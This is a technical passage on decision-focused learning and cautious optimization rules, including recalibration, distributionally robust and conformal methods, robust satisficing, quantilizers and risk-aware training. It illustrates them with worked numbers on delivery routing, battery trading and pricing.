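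Mixing squared error with regret moves training back toward ordinary accuracy training and adds a weight the analyst has to tune. Still, in the portfolio study by Lee, Jeon and colleagues, a mixture came first in six of eight comparisons. On the Dow shares with moderate risk aversion, the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was 0.52 with squared error alone, 0.76 with regret alone, and 1.31 with a mixture that was three-quarters regret. However, each comparison included three mixtures and only one model trained purely on each loss, so a mixture was more likely to come first by chance.

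Including squared error in the loss doesn't guarantee forecasts at the right level. The battery model that overestimated prices by Rs 2,449 already had such a term but had not trained for long enough. Clipping the forecasts during training raised the error slightly, to Rs 2,637. Once a forecast is above the cap, a small change to it has no effect on the clipped price, so neither part of the loss directly corrects it.

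With anchoring, the operator shifts each day's forecast so that its average price matches the average predicted by a separate, accuracy-trained model. Decision-focused training then determines only how prices differ within the day. For the variant trained on clipped forecasts, anchoring reduced first-year regret from 6.95 to 4.86 lakh. Yang and colleagues similarly limit their correction factor, which keeps every forecast close to that of an accuracy-trained model.

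Anchoring requires a second model, and that model's errors carry over into the forecast. It also corrects the forecast only in the direction the analyst has identified. An anchored battery forecast can still exaggerate the difference between peak and off-peak prices, which inflates the modeled profit. Anchoring can also do harm when the original level was good. On the 53 further days, giving the LASSO the regression's price level raised its regret by 0.67 lakh.

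### Repairs after training

Recalibration leaves the decision-trained model alone and corrects the value it reports. In the earlier example, the delivery firm corrected a constant shortfall, measured on held-out mornings, by adding 4 minutes to every quote. When the scale is wrong, the correction has to be a line instead. Suppose trips take 25 minutes on average when the model predicts 100 for its chosen route, and 35 minutes when it predicts 200. A straight line through these points gives

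expected time = 15 + 0.1 · predicted time

so the firm should quote 30 minutes when the model predicts 150. As before, every van keeps its route.

Fitting the line requires enough held-out cases, and the firm has to refit it when conditions change. The line also can't recover information the model never learned. If a model inflates its forecasts tenfold on some mornings and twofold on others, its decisions may be just as good, but no single line can correct both. The corrected quotes will be right on average but far off on many individual trips. The firm could instead get its quote for the chosen route from a separate model trained for accuracy, but in their refugee simulations, Bastani and colleagues found that such a model can overstate the value of decisions unlike those in its training data.

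Two of the adjustments that Wang and Hasuike tested change the size of forecasts but don't recalibrate them, because neither uses past results to check whether a forecast of 10% corresponds to a return of 10%. The first rescales each month's forecasts so that the best asset always has a predicted return of 10% and the worst −10%. A fund invested entirely in the top asset would then have a predicted return of over 200% a year, in good years and bad. The second clips forecasts at plus and minus 10%. Clipping cut monthly turnover on the Dow shares from about 96% to 59%, whereas rescaling left it unchanged because the ranking stayed the same.

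If the planner needs only the average value of the whole system, the most direct measure is the average realized value of its decisions on held-out cases. This figure doesn't depend on the forecasts, so inflation can't affect it. However, the held-out cases can't also train the model, and the average can be noisy. The newsvendor's daily cost has a standard deviation of about 14, so an average over 100 held-out days has a standard error of 1.4, about six times the optimism of 0.24 that the held-out days are meant to remove. Holding out data hardly seems worthwhile with one parameter and 100 days of records, but the case for it is stronger with a neural network that has thousands of parameters.

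Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The analyst splits the cases into, say, five groups, trains on four, scores the decisions on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been scored once. Because each model learns from only four-fifths of the cases, the estimate slightly understates the performance of a model trained on all of them, by about 0.03 a day for the newsvendor. Leaving out one case at a time almost eliminates this bias but requires a separate training run for every case. In the earlier example, with 1,000 cases and 50 passes through the data, that takes about 50 million calls to the solver, compared with about 200,000 for five groups.

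The correction in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* needs only one training run and comes close to the leave-one-out result in large samples, but the analyst must be able to calculate how the cost and the fitted parameters respond to small changes. Linear problems lack the necessary curvature, so the method first adds a smoothing term and then subtracts its value from the estimate.

All of these scores become optimistic again if the analyst uses them to choose among many models and then reports the best score. Scoring the chosen model on a further set of unused cases removes this bias, which is sometimes small. When Mukherjee and Panda chose their neural network's settings using the test days themselves, its regret fell only from 2.90 to 2.89.

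Scoring decisions on held-out data also requires knowing what the unchosen options would have achieved. Electricity markets publish this information, but health programmes don't have it, so they need a randomly selected comparison group to measure the value of their choices, as in the Indian trial.

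## Changing the optimizer instead of the model

Recalibration corrects the value that a planner sees, but the optimizer still selects whichever option looks best under the forecast, even if it looks best only because of a forecast error. A planner can instead keep the model and replace the rule that turns its forecasts into a decision. Cautious rules usually give up some average performance in return for a guarantee, and both the guarantee and the performance lost depend on what the planner assumes about the errors.

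### Planning against nearby distributions

Robust optimization picks the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over a set of plausible values for the unknown quantities. Distributionally robust optimization uses a set of probability distributions instead, and judges each decision by its highest expected cost under any of them. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) proves a guarantee for one such method.

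The planner has T past observations, each showing one of d possible scenarios. Let P̂ be the list of observed frequencies. The set contains every distribution P within a distance r of P̂, measured by relative entropy, which is larger the less likely P would be to produce the observed frequencies:

I(P̂, P) = Σ P̂(i) · log(P̂(i)/P(i)) ≤ r

A decision's robust cost is its highest expected cost over this set, and the planner takes the decision with the lowest robust cost. Van Parys and colleagues use the term "out-of-sample disappointment" for the probability that the chosen decision's true expected cost exceeds its predicted cost. This is a different quantity from the average shortfall called disappointment so far. Under their rule,

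probability of exceeding the prediction ≤ (T + 1)^d · e^(−rT)

If the true distribution lies within r of the observed frequencies, it belongs to the set, so no decision's true expected cost can exceed its robust cost. The prediction can fail only when that distance exceeds r, and the right-hand side limits the probability of that. The bound does not depend on how many decisions the optimizer compares, because whenever the true distribution is in the set, the guarantee holds for all of them.

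With r = 0, the rule uses average past costs. For a decision fixed in advance, the probability that the true cost exceeds this average typically approaches one half as data accumulate, because the average is about as likely to be too low as too high. The error still shrinks, so the average shortfall can be tiny even when this probability is near one half.

In the earlier ring-road example, accidents happen on one morning in ten and lengthen the trip from 20 minutes to 80. If the town route takes a constant 30 minutes, the ring road is the better choice, with a mean of 26. A firm with 100 recorded mornings, ten of them with accidents, wants the probability of exceeding its prediction to be at most 5%. The bound then requires r = 0.122. One distribution within that distance has accidents on 31% of mornings, which gives the ring road a robust cost of 38.4 minutes. The firm therefore sends the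 van through town and loses 4 minutes a trip on average. With 1,000 mornings and the same accident rate, r falls to 0.017 and the robust cost to 29.8 minutes, just low enough for the firm to choose the ring road. It then promises a trip of 29.8 minutes, and the trip takes 26 on average.

The rule is far more cautious here than 5% suggests, because its bound has to hold whatever the true probabilities are. Even if the firm had seen no accidents in 100 mornings, the ring road's robust cost would be 26.9 minutes, which is still above the true mean, so the prediction can't fail in this example. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of scenarios grows. Ten scenarios and 100 observations would require r = 0.49, and a network of 40 roads, each either clear or jammed, has more than a trillion scenarios.

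For small r, Van Parys and colleagues show that

robust cost ≈ average past cost + √(2r) · standard deviation of past costs

For the firm with 1,000 mornings, this adds 3.3 minutes, close to the exact 3.8. The addition is smaller for decisions with steadier costs, so it can move them to first place. The rule is also provably the least cautious one with its rate of protection. Any other continuous rule based on the observed frequencies that predicts a lower cost for even one possible dataset must, under some true distribution, fail with a probability that shrinks more slowly than e^(−rT). These results assume that the observations are independent and that future outcomes follow the same distribution.

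### Error ranges from held-out cases

Conformal prediction uses the errors of any fixed forecasting model to put a range around its forecasts, without assuming a particular distribution. Im and colleagues used this kind of method to set their safety margin for uncertain constraints. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, combine conformal prediction with robust optimization.

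1. The analyst chooses a score for the size of a forecast error, such as the largest error on any road that morning.
2. The analyst calculates the score for n held-out cases and sorts the results.
3. For a coverage level α, the threshold η is the score in position (n + 1)α, rounded up.
4. The optimizer picks the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over all values whose score is at most η.

With 99 held-out mornings and α = 0.9, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new morning is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the threshold with probability at least 90%. When it does, the realized cost can't exceed the worst case the optimizer allowed for. The promise therefore holds with probability at least 90%.

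This guarantee concerns the cost of an individual trip, whereas the one from Van Parys and colleagues concerns expected cost. It also holds for whichever route the optimizer chooses, because the range covers all roads together and the analyst fixes it beforehand. It does not limit how far the cost can exceed the promise on the remaining mornings.

Covering all roads together adds a large margin to a route's estimated travel time. If a city has 1,000 roads with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 minute, the 90% threshold for the largest error is about 3.9 minutes. The worst case puts that error on every road at once, so a route over 20 roads gets an extra 78 minutes. For a single route chosen in advance, 5.7 minutes would be enough for a 90% guarantee. A spherical range with the same coverage of all roads would add even more, about 145 minutes.

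Zhao and colleagues derive a general limit on the price for convex problems. When only the objective is uncertain and the score behaves like an ordinary distance, the promised cost exceeds the lowest cost achievable with perfect knowledge by at most

2η · sensitivity

whenever the true values fall within the range. Sensitivity is the most that the cost of the truly best decision can change per unit of score. For forecasts of 30 and 34 minutes with a threshold of 8, the optimizer promises 38 minutes for the ring road. The ring road might really take only 22, in which case the promise is 16 minutes, or 2η, too high. The realized cost is no higher than the promise in these cases, so regret obeys the same limit.

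Adding 8 minutes to both routes makes the promised time safer but doesn't change which route is chosen, whereas adding a margin based on each route's own reliability can. If the margin is 12 minutes for the ring road and 4 for the town route, the totals are 42 and 38 minutes, so the van goes through town.

The guarantee holds only on average, like the margin of Im and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for each kind of morning separately. A firm's actual coverage also depends on which mornings happen to be in the held-out sample. With 99 independent mornings and continuous scores, it typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

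Conformal ranges can be built around a decision-trained model's forecasts, but the inflated forecasts described earlier make the ranges needlessly wide. If a model overestimates every travel time by 20 minutes, a symmetric range must extend at least 20 minutes in each direction to cover the actual time. The promised time, at the top of the range, is then at least 40 minutes too high, which makes it very safe but almost useless to a customer.

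In simulations of a fractional knapsack problem, Zhao and colleagues report that their decisions realized 23.2% to 97.7% more value than those of two other robust methods. Their decisions nearly matched those of ordinary predict-then-optimize, which is not robust. In a case study of online grocery stock, they report better reliability and lower operating costs. They advise improving the forecast first. Adjusting the range to the estimated difficulty of each case can backfire if the second model, which estimates that difficulty, adds noise.

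### When the size of the error is unknown

Errors on held-out data are a poor guide to future errors if next year's traffic differs from last year's. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) considers forecasts that are usually accurate but have no usable bound on their error, as is common in machine learning. An ordinary robust plan for errors up to γ guarantees nothing if the error exceeds γ, while a plan for every conceivable error may be far too cautious.

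Their method, GARO, controls performance at all error sizes together. For a decision x and an error size γ, adversarial regret is

A(x, γ) = worst-case cost of x − lowest worst-case cost of any decision

where both worst cases cover forecast errors up to γ. The benchmark is therefore a planner who knows how large the error may be but not which error will occur. GARO chooses the decision with the smallest α such that A(x, γ) ≤ α · φ(γ) for every γ in the range considered. The function φ states how much extra loss the planner accepts as errors grow, and φ = 1 treats all error sizes alike.

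A fleet that can split between two routes illustrates the rule. Let the worst-case time be 20 + 4γ minutes on the ring road and 25 + γ minutes through town, where γ is between 0 and 5 and both delays can happen on the same day. The table gives the average time per van.

| Plan | Forecast exact (γ = 0) | Worst case at γ = 5 | Largest adversarial regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vans on the ring road | 20 | 40 | 10 |
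| All vans through town | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| One third on the ring road | 23.3 | 33.3 | 3.3 |

Ordinary optimization chooses the ring road, and robust optimization for γ = 5 chooses the town. GARO splits the fleet and is never more than 3.3 minutes a trip behind the benchmark, though it is that far behind on days when the forecast is exactly right. The guarantee needs no probabilities, but it holds only if the error lies within the chosen range. Kurtz and van Parys also stress that α may be large if no decision does well at every error size.

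Minimizing ordinary regret in the worst case is an older approach, and it can produce a plan that is less safe than one based on the forecast. In one example, a depot serves customers whose frustration grows with the square of their distance from it. The site with the lowest worst-case regret caused more frustration than the site based on the forecast, both when the forecast was right and in the worst case at every error size considered. Regret is high when a decision misses an unusually good opportunity, so a planner who minimizes it may give up protection against bad outcomes to avoid missing good ones.

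Kurtz and van Parys tested several rules on the task of buying 50 kinds of item at uncertain prices to meet a requirement as cheaply as possible. They combined five problems with five datasets of 5,000 price observations each. When prices were normally distributed, standard robust optimization gave the best balance between average and worst-case cost with very small uncertainty sets. Those sets contained none of the training or test cases, so the formal guarantee applied to none of them. The benefit probably came from spreading purchases over more items. Enlarging the sets eventually raised both the average and the worst cost on the test cases.

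GARO gave a better balance than the other rules for most settings of φ. When prices had rare extreme values, the more permissive settings kept the average cost low but had a higher worst-case cost than most of the other methods. On the normally distributed data, GARO took about 6 seconds to solve, while the other methods took around a second or less. Robust methods had room to help in this test because it allowed up to 100 units of each item. Kurtz and van Parys note that they made only a marginal difference when the limit was one unit.

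### Choosing a target that survives error

Satisficing, a term from Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, means accepting an option that meets a target without searching for the best one. Robust satisficing means choosing an option that would still meet the target if the model were wrong. In info-gap decision theory, which Ben-Haim developed, the planner picks the decision that allows the largest forecast error while still meeting the target.

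In the two-route example, the town route is the better choice under a limit of 27 minutes, because it stays within the limit until γ reaches 2, while the ring road does so only until γ reaches 1.75. Under a stricter limit of 26 minutes, the ring road is the better choice, because it stays within the limit until γ reaches 1.5 and the town route only until γ reaches 1. A strict limit can therefore lead to the riskier route, because the safe one leaves too little room below the limit.

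Long, Sim and Zhou proposed another version in 2023, which limits how quickly performance deteriorates. The planner sets a target f₀ and finds the decision with the smallest k such that

cost ≤ f₀ + k · forecast error, for every possible error

The number k is the decision's fragility. If the fleet can split between the routes, looser targets give these plans:

| Target when the forecast is exact | Share on the ring road | Extra minutes per unit of error |
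|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 22 | 60% | 2.8 |
| 24 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 25 | 0% | 1.0 |

As the first column shows, a target of 24 minutes a trip gives up 4 minutes compared with the modeled optimum of 20. In return, the planner gets a guarantee that covers errors of every size without a probability model. No plan can meet a target below 20. The method also fails if trip time can grow more than proportionally with the error, because no finite k is then large enough.

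Kurtz and van Parys prove that when costs are convex in the decision and concave in the unknowns, and a few technical conditions hold, at least one satisficing solution is also an ordinary robust solution for some error size. In such problems, choosing a target is another way to set the amount of caution. A target may still be easier to choose than an error size, since a manager is more likely to know an acceptable delivery time than a plausible distance between forecast and truth.

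Zhao and colleagues use held-out errors to attach probabilities to the target. If 90% conformal coverage corresponds to an error of 2 units, a plan with a target of 24 and a fragility of 1.6 takes at most 24 + 2 · 1.6 = 27.2 minutes with probability at least 90%. They also derive a certificate for a whole satisficing policy, which holds with confidence 1 − ε for n independent held-out cases:

probability of missing the target by more than Δ ≤ share of held-out cases with k · error > Δ, plus √(ln(1/ε)/(2n))

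With 500 cases and 95% confidence, the last term is 5.5 percentage points. If k times the error exceeded 3 minutes in 4% of those cases, the probability of missing the target by more than 3 minutes would be at most 9.5%.

### A safety margin for battery trading

A much simpler way for a trader to be cautious is to act only when the predicted gain exceeds a fixed margin. The earlier battery, for example, buys and resells one unit of energy at a total trading cost of 4.

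The true price gap varies from day to day and is normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The forecast gap equals the true gap plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. An ordinary optimizer trades whenever the forecast gap is above 4. A margin of 2 raises that threshold to 6. The table shows averages per day, including days without a trade.

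| Margin | Days with a trade | Modeled profit | Realized profit | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Without a margin, the predicted profit becomes a small loss, because many of the battery's trades come from forecasts that are too high. A margin of 2 reduces both disappointment and regret. Doubling the margin reduces disappointment further but raises regret, because the battery misses too many profitable trades. A trader who tunes the margin until results match predictions would therefore make it too large.

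The best margin here follows from Bayesian shrinkage. A forecast gap of 6 corresponds to an average true gap of 4, which just covers the trading cost. The same calculation can also give a negative margin. If the true gap averaged 6, the battery should trade at any forecast gap above 2, because a forecast that low is probably an underestimate. A margin of 2 would reduce profit there and raise disappointment from 0.44 to 0.56 a day, because it rules out trades that tend to earn more than predicted.

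A fixed margin guarantees nothing by itself. Its value depends on the typical size of the gap and of the error, so a trader has to test it on held-out days and revise it when the market changes.

### Random choice from a trusted distribution

The rules so far assume that the planner has the right objective but has estimated it badly. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 for cases where the objective may leave out something important. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the plans that experienced dispatchers would produce. It ranks the actions by modeled value, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws at random from that fraction.

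Write p(a) for the trusted probability of action a. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q and gives all other actions a probability of zero. An action that straddles the cut-off gets a partial share. For every action,

quantilizer's probability of a ≤ p(a)/q

Now let h(a) be any harm that an action may cause, with h(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

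expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the trusted distribution

Quantilizing doesn't require knowing h. With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If one in a million of the dispatchers' plans leads to a serious accident, at most one in 10,000 quantilized plans does. The worst case occurs when all the dangerous plans rank in the top 1%, perhaps because they save time by skipping a safety check that the model leaves out. An optimizer could then choose a dangerous plan every time.

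No other rule with the same protection has a higher expected modeled value than a quantilizer. To keep every possible harm within 1/q times its trusted level, a rule must never give an action more than 1/q times its trusted probability. A quantilizer maximizes expected modeled value within this limit by giving the highest-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the next, and so on until the total reaches one.

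The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If dispatchers' plans cause serious harm 1% of the time, a factor of 100 allows harm every time. The factors also multiply when harm depends on a combination of choices, so two separate quantilized decisions with q = 0.01 can make a dangerous pair 10,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

A quantilizer can fall far short of the best plan in routing and scheduling. If 100 vans must each take one of 100 jobs, and the driving time for each pairing is random and spread evenly between 0 and 60 minutes, a random assignment averages 30 minutes per van. The best 1% of random assignments average about 25 minutes, because good and bad pairings largely cancel out within each plan. The best assignment of all averages about 1 minute. Setting q to one in a million lowers the quantilizer's average only to about 21 minutes, while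 the bound allows a millionfold increase in harm.

Nearly all feasible plans are poor in problems like this, so dispatchers' plans are a better starting point than a uniform draw over feasible plans. If the dispatchers' plans are normally distributed with a mean of 5 minutes per van and a standard deviation of 1, the best 1% average 2.3 minutes. The firm then needs a way to generate many plans like the dispatchers'. It can generate 100 and choose the one the model ranks highest. The same hundredfold bound holds, because no plan is more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it is to appear in a single draw.

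### Estimation errors and wrong objectives

Suppose a firm minimizes driving time and its model leaves out the danger of sending vans past a school at opening time. A robust plan may allow for every plausible travel time and still send vans past the school. More data won't help, because the records contain only times. The firm could add a penalty for passing schools and treat its size as uncertain, but only after someone has noticed the problem. A quantilizer limits this harm without anyone having to identify it, provided that dispatchers usually avoid the school.

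Quantilizers are much less useful against ordinary estimation error. With 1,000 options whose true values and estimation errors are independent standard normal draws, the option with the highest estimate looks worth 4.6 on average but is worth 2.3. A random draw from the top 1% looks worth about 3.8 and is worth 1.9. Quantilizing lowers disappointment from 2.3 to 1.9, but it lowers the realized value by the same amount. Halving all the estimates would remove the average disappointment and still select the option with the highest estimate.

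The table compares what each rule needs and what it costs in the examples above.

| Rule | Main requirement | Protects against | Price in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust optimization | independent data from a stable distribution | errors in estimated probabilities | 4 minutes a trip with 100 mornings of data |
| Conformal robust optimization | new cases exchangeable with held-out ones | forecast errors of ordinary size | up to 78 minutes added to the promise |
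| GARO | a range that contains the error | forecast errors of unknown size | 3.3 minutes a trip if the forecast is exact |
| Robust satisficing | an achievable target | loss that grows quickly with forecast error | 4 minutes a trip for a target of 24 |
| Safety margin | a margin tuned on past results | trades that look good by mistake | missed profits if the margin is too large |
| Quantilizer | a trusted distribution with little harm | harms missing from the objective | about 24 minutes per van with random plans |

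### Training and managing risk together

A planner can also build caution into decision-focused training. Average regret can be low even when rare disasters occur, so one approach minimizes the average regret over the worst cases, known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

Suppose two models are compared on ten past mornings. The first might have no regret on nine of them and 30 minutes on the tenth, an average of 3 minutes, while the second might have 4 minutes every morning. Ordinary decision-focused training selects the first because its average is lower. Training on the worst 10% of cases selects the second, whose tail average is 4 minutes instead of 30. The firm then accepts 1 more minute of regret a day on average to avoid an occasional very late delivery. If the loss is a weighted combination of the overall average and the tail average, a 4% weight on the tail is enough to select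 the second model.

Tail training uses data less efficiently, because only the worst cases influence the tail average. With 1,000 past mornings and a 10% tail, about 100 mornings determine the average, and that set changes as the model learns. Tail training also still leaves the modeled value unconstrained, because tail regret, like average regret, does not depend on the scale of the forecasts.

*Gen-DFL*, a 2025 paper on decision-focused generative learning, makes the optimizer cautious during training. Its model generates many possible sets of costs for each case, and the optimizer plans for the most expensive sets instead of a single forecast. This can capture dependence between costs, such as two roads that tend to jam together, which separate error ranges for each cost ignore. The method protects against high costs only if the expensive sets are realistic, and planning for a small share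 of them requires many samples. If the model generates 200 sets and the optimizer plans for the worst 5%, only ten affect the decision.

Inference-aware policy optimization looks for a policy that has both a high estimated gain and a good chance of proving significantly better than current practice in a later test. Policies that depart sharply from past decisions tend to have large estimated gains but also large standard errors, because the data contain few similar decisions.

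For example, a bold policy might have an estimated gain of 10 with a standard error of 8, and a modest one an estimated gain of 6 with a standard error of 2.5. If both estimates are right, a test at the usual 5% level would confirm the bold policy about 24% of the time and the modest one about 67% of the time, but the modest policy's expected gain is 4 units lower. This comparison overstates the bold policy's performance, because the optimizer's curse inflates uncertain estimates most.

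## Does better training weaken the case for mild optimization?

Mild optimization costs something every time the model is right. In the earlier job-assignment example, the best 1% of dispatchers' plans averaged 2.3 minutes of driving per van, and the best possible plan about 1 minute. For 100 vans working 250 days a year, the difference comes to about 540 hours of driving. A firm that accepts such a loss needs a good reason, and decision-focused training might remove it. The argument has four premises:

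1. Planners need mild optimization because modeled optima overstate real performance.
2. Decision-focused training reduces the harm from that error.
3. The reduction survives deployment.
4. The objective that scores the decisions is the right one.

The argument against mild optimization holds even with imperfect forecasts, as long as the harm left after training is smaller than the value that mild optimization gives up.

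### A false promise or a bad decision

Overstated performance alone is a weak reason for mild optimization. If the only problem is that the promised value is too high, the planner can recalibrate it and keep the same decision, regardless of how the model was trained.

An inaccurate forecast can lead to a bad decision when someone compares it with an option outside the model. Suppose a firm's vans always take the best route and average 34 minutes a trip, but the model predicts 30. A courier company offers to make the same trips in 32. The firm keeps its own vans and loses 2 minutes a trip, even though its regret over routes is zero. Training on routes alone can't reveal this mistake. If the analyst adds the courier to the options during training, keeping the vans produces a regret of 2 minutes, and training can then raise the model's forecasts.

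The case for mild optimization is stronger when model errors lead to bad decisions that training doesn't prevent, or when the objective leaves out a harm. Decision-focused training prevents some bad decisions, but mainly when the model family is wrong in a way that affects them, so model errors will still lead to bad decisions in some systems after training. A firm can compare the two methods on held-out cases, but only if its records show what the alternatives would have cost.

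### Records of one route only

Many firms record only the total time of each trip. *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) adapts decision-focused training to such records. "Bandit feedback" means that the data show the result only for the decision taken.

Because costs are linear, the firm can estimate the times of some routes it hasn't tried. Suppose every trip uses road A or B out of the depot and then road C or D into town. Trips average 30 minutes by A and C, 34 by A and D, and 33 by B and C. Switching from C to D adds 4 minutes, so a trip by B and D should take 37, although no van has tried that route. The simulated 5-by-5 grid in the study has 70 routes, and the expected times of 18 suitably chosen ones determine all the others.

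This works only if past trips cover enough combinations of roads and the dispatchers' choices didn't depend on unrecorded information about travel times. If they sent vans along B only when the radio reported it clear, and nobody recorded the reports, B will look faster than it usually is.

The analyst fits a second model to the trip totals, uses it to estimate the missing costs, and trains the forecasting model against those estimates. A "doubly robust" version corrects the estimates with actual results. Suppose past dispatchers chose between two routes by tossing a coin, and the second model predicts 26 minutes for a route that really takes 32. On mornings when the van took that route, the method replaces 26 with

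26 + (32 − 26)/0.5 = 38

On the other mornings it keeps 26, so the average is correctly 32. If dispatchers had used the route only one time in ten, the corrected figure would be 86 on the mornings they used it, and the average would still be right but far noisier.

Hu and colleagues tested the approach with SPO+ on 1,600 simulated trips. In the table, a wrong model omits two of the higher-order terms in the true relationship. Regret is a percentage of the best expected cost, and the last column uses the second model's estimates without the correction.

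| Forecasting model | Model of missing costs | Two-stage regret | Decision-focused regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 0.35% | 0.16% |
| wrong | correct | 8.34% | 0.54% |
| correct | wrong | 0.35% | 7.47% |
| wrong | wrong | 8.34% | 7.41% |

Two-stage training doesn't use the second model, so its figures repeat. Decision-focused training greatly improved a wrong forecasting model when the estimates of missing costs were good. When both models were wrong, its advantage shrank to less than one percentage point. When the forecasting model was correct but the estimates were bad, decision-focused training had about 20 times the regret of two-stage training. The doubly robust correction lowered the regret in the bottom two rows, but only to about 6.4%.

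Hu and colleagues recommend a flexible model for the missing costs and a simpler one for the decisions. But a firm with a correct model of the missing costs could use it to choose routes directly, which would reduce regret to about 0.35% in this test. The recommendation makes the most sense when the firm needs a simple forecasting model for other reasons.

### Decisions that change the outcome

A shop's price affects how much it sells, whereas one van hardly affects the traffic. In *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making*, Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025) study problems like the shop's, in which the decision affects the outcome being predicted. The shop can't calculate the usual decision loss because that would require sales figures for prices it never charged.

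Suppose a shop has charged 4, 5 and 6 and sold 60, 55 and 50 units. The line 80 − 5 · price fits these records exactly. It predicts that revenue is highest at a price of 8, with sales of 40 and revenue of 320. But a competitor charges 7, and at a price of 8 the shop sells only 25 units, for revenue of 200. The shortfall from the prediction is 120. The regret is at least 100, because the shop earned 300 at a price of 6. More data at prices between 4 and 6 wouldn't reveal the problem.

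Cristian and colleagues train on the squared difference between the predicted and observed values of past decisions. Unlike most decision-focused losses, this one measures the accuracy of the promised value instead of regret. But it measures this only at prices the shop has tried, where the straight line has zero loss.

They therefore add a robust rule, which keeps every model in the family whose loss is within a set margin of the lowest and picks the decision with the best worst case over those models. If the family contains a demand curve that drops at a price of 7, revenue at 8 could be as low as 200, so the shop stays at 6, where the records support revenue of 300. With a suitable margin, the kept models include the family's best one with high probability. If the family contains only straight lines, though, the rule still picks a price close to 8.

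Even with better training, the shop in this example still relies on restraint. It avoids the bad price because the optimizer keeps to decisions that the data support, and a rule that picked from past prices would have avoided it too.

### Plans with many steps

In a sequential problem, each decision affects the situation in which the next one is made. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving between states. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) turns such a problem into a linear program whose unknowns are how often the plan visits each state and takes each action there.

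The predicted probabilities determine which visit frequencies are feasible in the program, and this can make the training loss misleading. Suppose a van earns 100 on each day it runs and nothing on days in the garage, and each repair takes a day. A model that predicts a breakdown on 10% of running days implies that the van runs 91% of the time. If the true breakdown rate is 50%, the van runs only 67% of the time. Multiplying true daily earnings by predicted frequencies gives 91 a day, but the van earns an average of 67. A model that predicted no breakdowns would score 100, so training on this score favours optimistic models.

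Zhao and colleagues add a penalty for visit frequencies that the true probabilities rule out. They prove that, with this penalty, the true parameters give the lowest possible loss. But the analyst has to know the true probabilities for the training cases, and the proof doesn't cover the random smoothing that their best-performing versions also use.

In a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart, average regret was about 3 for the best of these versions and 45 for two-stage training. The gains on an inventory problem were modest because two-stage training already did well there.

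A hospital can't run every policy to see what it achieves, as a simulator can. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) trains digital twins, which are models that simulate a real system under different policies, to rank a set of candidate policies correctly. It estimates each policy's value from past records with fitted Q-evaluation, which learns how much total reward to expect after each action if the policy is followed from then on. The training loss penalizes both simulation errors and disagreement between the twin's ranking and the ranking from these estimates.

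One of their small examples shows how a model fitted for accuracy can rank actions wrongly. An action a changes the state by a − a³, but the twin can only fit a straight line to data covering actions from −1.5 to 1.5. The best-fitting line has a slope of about −0.35, so the twin predicts that an action of 0.58 lowers the state, when it actually raises it by 0.38. Training on the correct ranking gives the line a positive slope, which fits worse overall but ranks the candidate actions correctly.

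Across six simulated control tasks, ranking-based training cut average regret by 54%, from 4.08 to 1.88, but raised prediction error by 17%. In a simulated cancer-treatment task, it roughly halved regret, including for treatment plans not used in training. These results are encouraging, but the researchers collected the control-task data by running every candidate policy. The value estimates are likely to be worse for policies unlike any in the data. The ranking loss also depends only on differences in value between policies, so it does little to keep the promised value of the chosen policy accurate.

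### Conditions that change

A firm can keep training its model after deployment. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues study a planner who updates the model after every decision. Each round, the planner sees the features, forecasts the costs, decides, and then learns the true cost of every option.

Regret here is measured against the best single model in the family over all T rounds, not against the best decisions. The upper bound on average regret shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), apart from a term for imperfect training. Halving the shrinking part takes 16 times as many rounds, so a firm that updates its model daily would need 16 years to halve the value it had after one year. Actual regret may fall much faster.

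A stricter comparison allows a different best model in each round. The guarantee is then proportional to

((1 + P)/T)^(1/4)

where P is the total distance that the approximately best model moves over the T rounds. If conditions settle down, P stops growing and the guarantee improves. If they keep changing at the same average rate, P grows in proportion to T and the guarantee stops improving.

Over 5,000 rounds of simulated data, Capitaine and colleagues' methods chose cheaper options than online versions of accuracy training and SPO+, despite larger forecast errors. The forecasting model was linear but the true relationship was strongly curved, which favours decision-focused training. The true parameters varied randomly around a fixed centre, so the experiment does not show how quickly a model would recover from a lasting change, such as a new bridge.

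### Corrupted inputs

A model's inputs can be wrong because sensors fail or because someone has a reason to falsify the data. In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), Farhat tested ten decision-focused methods and two-stage training against two attacks that make small changes to the inputs. One attack chooses the changes to increase forecast error as much as possible, and the other chooses them to increase regret as much as possible.

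Small changes to several inputs can together change a decision. Suppose the predicted gap between two routes is 4 minutes and depends on eight inputs, each with a weight of 3. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.2 in the worst direction moves the gap by 4.8 minutes and changes the route. Random errors of the same size would typically move it by only 1.7 minutes.

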